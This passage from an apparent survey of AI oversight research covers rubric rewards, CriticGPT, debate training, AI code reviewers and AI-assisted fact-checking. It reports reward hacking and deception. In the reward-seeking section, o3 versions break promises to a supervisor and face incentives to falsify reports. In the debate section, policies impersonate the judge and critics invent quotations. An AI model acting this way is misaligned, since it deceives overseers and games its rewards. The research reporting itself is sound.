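Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a model about ten points better than the full run with dropout did.

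Nearly every setting was also run only once. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for the model with 4 billion parameters, comes from one of two runs with the same settings. The other run averaged 23.1, almost exactly the score without dropout. The science gains are more convincing, since removing 30% of the criteria also helped at all three model sizes, by 2.4 to 6.4 points.

A variant that removes similar criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. This makes sense because rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, and if two copies each have a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both disappear only a quarter of the time. But the 2.8-point gain again depends on which of the repeated medical runs one compares. With the earlier pair, the variant did 1.1 points worse.

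Because stopping at the right moment is so valuable, a way to find that moment without an outside judge may be more useful than dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together, because the policy already writes roughly what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end every time, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

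### Better rubrics before and during training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for finding a rubric's weaknesses before training begins. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. A third then revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

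RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better of two known answers the higher score 77.1% of the time on average over nine sets of questions, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. That test used fixed answers, but three models were also trained against the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

The attacks may not resemble what a policy does in training. An attack counts only if the response meets every criterion, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model still met fewer than half. It gained reward by sacrificing accuracy and brevity to meet more criteria, and a search for perfect scores could easily miss this. The attacker also has to think of faults in advance.

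Rubrics that change during training avoid that last problem, because they can respond to what the policy has learned to do. Rezaei, who worked on the Mahmoud study, had earlier developed such a method with other colleagues. It compares pairs of answers during training and uses the differences to update the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues name it as a natural next step but did not test it, so they report no exploitation rate for a rubric that keeps changing. New criteria would not prevent verifier failure, because a weak verifier can misapply them just as it misapplied the old ones.

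Adjusting scores for length is a more direct response to padded answers. Viswanathan and colleagues report AlpacaEval results with and without this adjustment. It reduced their checklist-trained model's gain from 2.7 points to 0.9, and the gain from the Skywork reward model from 11.3 to 5.3. On Arena-Hard, however, a similar adjustment for style increased the checklist's gain from 3.3 to 5.6 points, so length does not account for all the improvement.

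The same question arises for HealthBench, where the score of Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while its answers grew by two-thirds. Some of the extra text presumably contained useful advice, but a length adjustment treats useful text and padding alike. It also doesn't penalize a false statement in a short answer. If developers apply it only when they report results, it makes comparisons fairer but doesn't change the training incentive.

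### Models that follow the grader

All these repairs make the reward harder to exploit, but training might still teach a model to infer what its grader rewards and do that, even when it recognizes that its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They looked for it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

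Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that follows either one behaves the same way. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards one thing and an OpenAI leadership that wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy does what its documents describe the grader as rewarding, the model is giving the grader more weight than the leadership. The researchers didn't use the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognized such prompts as a test and answered accordingly.

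In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to complete the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report had a similar result. The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to compare the grader's influence with that of users, the leadership and invented European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to all three. The relative influence of the other three changed comparatively little, which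 suggests that the late model was not just more responsive to the documents in general.

They then examined a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one question of style, the model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model with similar training, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

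The grader in these documents was a program that scored code automatically, not a verifier with a rubric, and most of the tasks were short. The evidence of growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model. But the proposed mechanism does not depend on code. Following the grader earns a high reward on almost any task, so longer and more varied training more strongly rewards learning to follow it.

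If rubric training has the same effect, a better verifier will solve only part of the problem. It will give less reward for false or missing content, which helps, as Mahmoud and colleagues' strong verifier showed. But the more accurate the verifier is, the less training can distinguish a model whose goal is to answer well from one whose goal is to match a correct prediction of the verifier's marks. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the first. Højmark and colleagues expect the two to behave differently where the grader is absent or mistaken, and high scores from an excellent verifier are weak evidence of how a model will behave there.

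## AI critics that point out flaws in summaries and code

An AI critic can point to the line where a particular answer goes wrong, which a rubric can't do because people usually write it before they see the answers. OpenAI tested critics on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024, and a later system now reviews code for the company and its customers. In both experiments, people who had a critic's help reported more flaws. The evidence that critics help people choose the better of two answers is much weaker, although most RLHF ratings are choices of this kind.

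### Critics for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticize summaries that cover one aspect of a text. In one example, the model criticized a summary for placing a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game.

OpenAI's contractors supplied the training data in three rounds. They first wrote summaries for a model to imitate. They then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and a new model learned to imitate both. Finally, they judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and the model also learned to predict these judgments. The final training set contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of critiques. The same model wrote and criticized the summaries, so the critic had the same knowledge as the summarizer.

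In the main experiment, contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary, without a time limit. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the most promising first, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

With the critic's help, contractors found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose.

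These figures may mean only that raters became stricter, because the ordinary summaries had no reference label. The misleading summaries provide a better test, since their writers had recorded the flaw in each one. Contractors found it 27% of the time without the critic's help and still only 45% of the time with it. The paper's summary gives this increase as 50%, but these figures imply about 67%.

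The same authors also judged whether each flaw that contractors reported was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws reported without the critic and 71% of those reported with it. With the critic, the number of valid flaws reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, so the number of invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Saunders and colleagues first tried a task closer to RLHF, in which a rater compares answers. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the reference label. Critiques written by people made a single rater more accurate, but the model's critiques gave only a small gain that could have been due to chance. The 2022 model wrote less helpful critiques than people did, so a better critic might have helped more.

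A further experiment suggests a limit on what any critic can pass on to a rater. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each summary contained a flaw, and in the second, it wrote a critique of each summary and a person judged how serious the criticism was. The first method selected better summaries, and its advantage didn't shrink in larger models. The model could apparently detect some flaws that it couldn't explain, though part of the advantage may have come from irrelevant clues, such as a writing style that the model associated with careless contractors.

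### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to programs that ChatGPT had written. Its critic, CriticGPT, was based on a GPT-4 model and trained with RLHF.

Training a critic this way raises an awkward problem. Contractors have to rate the critiques, but a contractor who hasn't noticed a bug can't tell that a critique has missed it. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert the bugs themselves. The full procedure has five steps:

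1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's programs to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also try the program on an existing critic, which should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentions the inserted bug, misses a serious problem, raises a trivial complaint or reports a problem that isn't there. They also give an overall rating.
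3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic against the reward model.
5. When someone uses the critic, a search produces 28 critiques of the program and selects one.

In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate empty lists. The contractor changed one line so that the function created several references to the same list. The output still looks like a row of empty lists, but anything a user adds to one appears in all of them.

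Inserting bugs made the ratings more consistent, because contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered programs, the critics did much worse in automatic tests.

### Coverage against false alarms

A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs, but it also reports more trivial or hallucinated problems. In one published critique, CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "safedir" and checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check, but it exaggerated the seriousness of several other points, such as the program's failure to support writing to files.

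The search in the fifth step lets developers choose how many comments they want without training the critic again. It forces the critic to quote part of the program and comment on it, generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends those with further comments. After four rounds, it selects the critique with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

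Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search selects the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it selects the longer one. In most of the experiments, McAleese and colleagues used a setting that gave an average of four comments.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training a policy, because the relative harm of missed and hallucinated bugs depends on how well raters filter the comments. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a policy separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

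### CriticGPT compared with contractors

The human reviewers came from the group of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in most of the examples, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and a version of ChatGPT with no special training as a critic still each caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

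McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance: the contractors wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know a particular programming library, and some bugs were hard to find. Expertise therefore seems to explain part of the difference, but less of it than thoroughness does. The researchers also accept that some people could surely outperform the models.

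The comparison on inserted bugs favors CriticGPT somewhat, because the critic had trained on many other bugs from the same source. McAleese and colleagues therefore ran a second test on natural errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of these comparisons, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs. This second test favors human critics, because it includes only errors that a person had already caught.

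To test teams, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added new ones.

| Who wrote the critique | Completeness | Hallucinated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher than contractor alone | Most |

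With the same number of false alarms, the teams wrote more complete critiques than CriticGPT could alone at any setting. The humans on the teams mostly filtered out the critic's false alarms. In an RLHF pipeline, that would keep some good programs from getting bad ratings, but it would rarely catch a bug that the critic had missed.

Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people slightly more often, but the difference is within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that adding a person made the critiques worse.

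### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

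The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from a second look at "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that the critic helped people find four times as many faults. The total number found depends on what share of answers the critic flagged, which the researchers don't report. The table shows two possibilities for 1,000 answers, assuming that 24% of flagged answers have a serious fault in both cases.

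| | Critic flags 100 answers | Critic flags 400 answers | Second look at all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Answers substantially downgraded | 24 | 96 | 60 |

The experiment suggests that each human review finds about four times as many faults when a critic chooses the answers. Critics therefore find more faults in total only if they flag more than a quarter of the answers. The higher yield per review is still useful, especially because CriticGPT had trained mainly on code. Ranking flagged answers by the reward model's score for the critique improved the results further.

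Some of the 24% may also reflect over-reliance on the critic. The second contractor saw the accusation while rating the answer, and a persuasive but mistaken critique could have lowered the rating. To measure this, the researchers would have needed to include false critiques of good answers and count how often contractors accepted them.

### Ratings with a known right answer

In an experiment described only in their paper's appendix, McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques from CriticGPT's predecessors improved people's verdicts. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, in which one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve the contractors' accuracy.

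The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They had sampled many solutions to find correct ones, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search. Models have improved a lot since then, so a current critic might well help with those same problems. But the models it critiques now make mistakes that are harder to find, so critics have to improve too.

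Neither OpenAI study found a clear gain in how often raters' choices between answers matched a reference label. The gains appeared when people listed flaws or rated critiques. These abilities are related to choosing the better answer, but a rater can list three real flaws in the better answer and none in the worse one, and then choose the worse one.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They write that an ideal evaluation would compare policies trained with and without it, but that they lacked the resources to do this. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better ratings and a better policy. They warn that this assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases but add consistent ones of their own.

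Reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Since contractors seldom added comments to its draft critiques, ratings made with its help would probably miss the same errors.

### Training a policy with a critic and an AI judge

A Google DeepMind experiment comes close to the missing test, though its judge is a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution's final answer was correct. In some runs the judge read only the solution, and in others it also read a critique.

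One model played both the policy and the critic. The policy received more reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic received more when the judge rejected it, so both improved during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one run where they used them for training to show what that would achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
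|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge and the known answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy close to its peak later in training, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward continued to rise.

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Almost every solution contained them by 60% of the way through training. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the judge read critiques, it continued to check the mathematics step by step.

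The critic may not account for all of the improvement, because slower training could also delay reward hacking. To keep training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate in the runs with a critic, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. However, another comparison supports the critic. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, it stayed more accurate when the policy could reply to the critique than when there was only the critique, and both versions trained two roles.

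Critics also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, they soon won almost every case with long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. Even then, critics instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, because they received no reward for agreeing. Against the weakened judge, they invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticisms.

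Critics like CriticGPT stay the same while the policy changes. In preliminary results from Kenton and colleagues, training with fixed critics went no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the policy. With human raters, this would mean collecting new ratings throughout training, since the raters would also have to judge the critic's changing arguments.

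*RLAC* (2025), another method with a changing critic, avoids rewarding persuasive but false criticism. The critic names one claim that is probably wrong, and an external checker looks it up. The critic earns a reward only if the claim appears in the answer and is false.

The researchers tested this on short biographies written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks. The same checker supplied the rewards and the test scores, so the gain may be overstated. The researchers' method also requires a reliable checker, and developers turn to human raters mainly when they don't have one.

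In *RLTHF* (2025), people corrected ratings from an AI model. They labeled only 6 to 7% of the data, chosen as the examples where human labels would be most useful. Policies trained on the combined ratings won more comparisons than policies trained on human ratings alone. This shows that AI help with ratings can improve the trained policy, although a policy can win comparisons without giving more correct answers. The method has no critic, so the result doesn't show whether critiques make people harder to mislead.

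### Code reviewers in production

OpenAI now uses an AI code reviewer that grew out of this research, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It checks every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared program). By October 2025, it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

CriticGPT had access to only a short piece of code. The newer reviewer can search the whole project and run programs, which helps it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also attributed incorrect AI comments to missing context, with 32% citing missing knowledge of the project and 28% citing code or documents outside the proposed change.

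Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected benefit:

benefit = P(correct) × value of the fix − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a fix saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves an average of 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. At 20%, the average is 12 − 5 − 8 = −1, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. If the fix would save only 5 minutes, even a comment with an 80% chance of being correct takes more time than it saves on average.

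For training rewards, by contrast, Trębacz and colleagues prefer an automatic check that catches as many errors as possible. They tolerate more false alarms because no engineer has to read them. A critic for human raters falls between these cases. It should mention even doubtful problems if raters can check them quickly, but that checking still takes their time.

In human evaluations on open-source projects, the specially trained reviewer made fewer incorrect comments than GPT-5 given only the proposed change. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. Other reports give very different acceptance rates. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a one-week trial of a security reviewer on two production lines, and *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examines AI reviewers on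 the code-sharing site GitHub. Alenezi (2026), *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, includes a figure from the appliance maker Beko.

| Reviewer | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Tool at Beko | The comment's status became "resolved" | 73.8% |
| iCodeReviewer, first production line | Developers accepted the comment | 84% for C/C++, 71% for Java |
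| AI reviewers on GitHub, newcomers' code | The author addressed a valid comment | 16% |
| AI reviewers on GitHub, most experienced contributors' code | The author addressed a valid comment | 3.3% |

Acceptance on iCodeReviewer's second production line remained low. The figures can't be compared with each other, and none measures precision, the share of comments that are correct. This is clearest in the GitHub figures, which cover only valid comments, yet authors still ignored most of them. An author can also change good code because of a mistaken comment, and that would count as a success.

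A "resolved" comment may not mean that anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a program accepts negative quantities. A developer then reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated without changing what the program does. A later fix might reject negative numbers but still accept zero. Alenezi built artificial code histories to study such cases. In these, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. The rate may be much lower in real projects.

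Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. This would be better evidence than acceptance, but they give no figures. They warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. This over-reliance is more dangerous when the reviewer withholds comments to avoid false alarms.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no leading AI company has documented using scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise models that may be more capable than they are) in production. OpenAI's reviewer could count as an exception, since it helps engineers judge code they might not have time to check themselves. But it reviews proposed changes to software rather than helping contractors produce the ratings that train a policy.

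The reviewer also runs on the same underlying model that writes much of the code. Engineers acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, compared with 53% of those on human-written code. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing power, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on the agent's code than on people's. Bugs written by the model may be harder to find, but the reviewer may also make some of the same mistakes that produced them. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many errors both the reviewer and the engineers missed.

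## AI help for people checking facts

A critic such as CriticGPT gives raters a conclusion that they can simply accept. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether raters judge more accurately when an AI assistant shows them evidence without its conclusion. They also tested whether people need to rate every item or only those on which an AI rater has low confidence. Both ideas worked in the first experiments. Once the raters had more practice, sending them only the low-confidence items still helped, but showing them evidence no longer did.

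### The sentences and the assistant

The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The researchers dropped a sentence if any of the three thought it needed no checking.

The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a site where people take part in online studies for pay, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Raters could search the web. They marked each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the researchers counted the last three as inaccurate.

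The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
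5. It gives a verdict on each claim and then on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the level of agreement became its confidence:

confidence = attempts that gave the most common verdict / all valid attempts

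If the AI judges a sentence accurate in 31 of 33 attempts, its confidence is 0.94, and if it does so in only 20, its confidence is 0.61. The AI was right more often on these sentences when its confidence was higher.

### Sending people the low-confidence sentences

Routing means deciding item by item whether to use the AI's verdict or a person's. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority vote of several people. On the 280 sentences sent to people, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

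| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts out of 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with unassisted people on 280 sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| AI, with evidence-assisted people on 280 sentences | 91.3% | 167 |

(The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the human majority, which is still below the AI's figure.) The last arrangement removed 69 of the AI's 236 errors, or about 29%, although people rated only 15% of the sentences.

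Better raters could not have removed many more errors. The 280 sentences decided by people contained about 111 of the AI's errors. The other 125 were in sentences where the AI was more confident, so people's verdicts were not used. Even perfect raters would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. A higher threshold would send people more of the AI's errors, but also many more sentences on which the AI is usually more accurate than they are. Above a threshold of about 0.74, routing sentences to people was no more accurate than using the AI alone.

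Those 125 errors would matter most in training, because a policy could learn to write the kinds of false sentence that the AI rater accepts with high confidence, so people would never check them. A developer could look for this by also having people check a random sample of high-confidence sentences. Jain and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results cover only the first of the two tests of a remedy.

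They also chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they did not set it on separate data, which probably makes routing look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

### How much to show the raters

Jain and colleagues compared forms of help by dividing raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

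| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

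The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

Only the quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the assistant sometimes found good sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a rater who saw only the sources could still reach the right one. The overall result is not very strong (p = 0.023), because with nine displays compared against one group, a difference this large could occur by chance up to one time in five.

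The reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right but caused the most over-reliance when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

Which display is best therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of sentences on which it is right, the average effects in percentage points are:

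evidence only = 8.0 × p + 2.5 × (1 − p)

evidence, reasoning and verdicts = 14.7 × p − 16.5 × (1 − p)

For the 280 sentences, *p* is 0.605, so the evidence adds about 6 points and the fuller display about 2. If the effects were the same elsewhere, the fuller display would be better only where the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. But people add little in those cases, because the AI's own verdicts are usually more accurate than theirs. The assistant that looks best on a whole dataset may therefore be a poor choice for the cases routed to people.

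Warnings and bonus pay did not prevent over-reliance. The displays warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading. In a separate experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

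The assistant wrote one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate, which made a debate with one turn and no replies. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when one of the arguments was right. Khan and colleagues' judges gained much more from two opposing advisers, but they couldn't read the story, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web. The debate was also twice as long as any other display, and the assistant had no training in arguing for a given side. Some raters may have ignored the debate.

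### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found the same trade-off two years earlier. They had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims under one of five conditions. The claims were based on Wikipedia, and other people had written them to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, generated the explanations from the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages and was right about 78% of the claims.

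| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Model's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The rows all use the same split, based on the single explanation, even where participants didn't see it. Overall accuracy was 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% for the claim alone. Participants took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. A developer who looked only at these averages would choose the explanation, although it left people less accurate than guessing when it was wrong. Participants who saw the explanation would have done slightly better by accepting the model's verdict every time.

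Showing participants arguments for both sides of a claim reduced their over-reliance on the model, but it lowered their accuracy in cases where the single explanation was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. The model's argument for the claim repeated that rank and its argument against gave the true rank, fifth, so a participant with no other source had to decide which argument sounded better.

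People who saw both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the passages. These comparisons are rough, since each condition had only 16 people and the model was wrong on about a fifth of the claims.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a larger effect with a newer model. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, they had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI model's explanation.

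| What participants saw | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues report the first two columns. The last two follow from them and the 30% share of wrong answers. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the false positive rate was about three times as high with the explanation as with the paragraphs. The explanation also gave a much weaker training signal. *J*, which measures how well approval separates correct answers from wrong ones, was about 0.65 with the article and with the paragraphs, but 0.39 with the explanation.

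The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An assistant that tried to find errors would presumably mislead people less often.

Explanations seem less harmful when people can easily check them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people predictions from an AI fact-checker, half of them wrong, with two source documents they could open with one click. People accepted 35.5% of the wrong predictions without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

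Overall, 64% of participants opened both source documents for every claim, but the share was 83% without an explanation and 55 to 57% with one. The task may also have discouraged over-reliance on the AI, because participants chose between using its prediction and doing more research. Choosing more research is easier than deciding that a fluent explanation is wrong, and raters in RLHF rarely have that option.

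### What changed when the raters had practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment on all 1,918 sentences with the same pool of raters. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% overall, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Showing raters evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on those 280 sentences, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

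| Help for people on the 280 sentences | Earlier rounds, routed accuracy | Later round, routed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | | 88.9% |

The best result, 91.3%, is weak evidence for the assistant. It came from a later study open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% it is compared with came from the first round. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the evidence with that of practice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain. In the later round, where people worked with and without evidence during the same period, the difference was only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The comparison of ten separate groups, in which newer raters improved from 67.3% to 73.3%, is better evidence for the assistant.

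Practice is the most obvious reason the raters improved, especially since some had done fact-checking tasks for other teams. But they had also used the assistant, and may have learned from it which searches work and which sources to trust. If so, the later comparison understates the assistant's benefit, because the unassisted raters had already learned from it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In it, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, then discussed them with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by 21% during these conversations. But on new items that they judged alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

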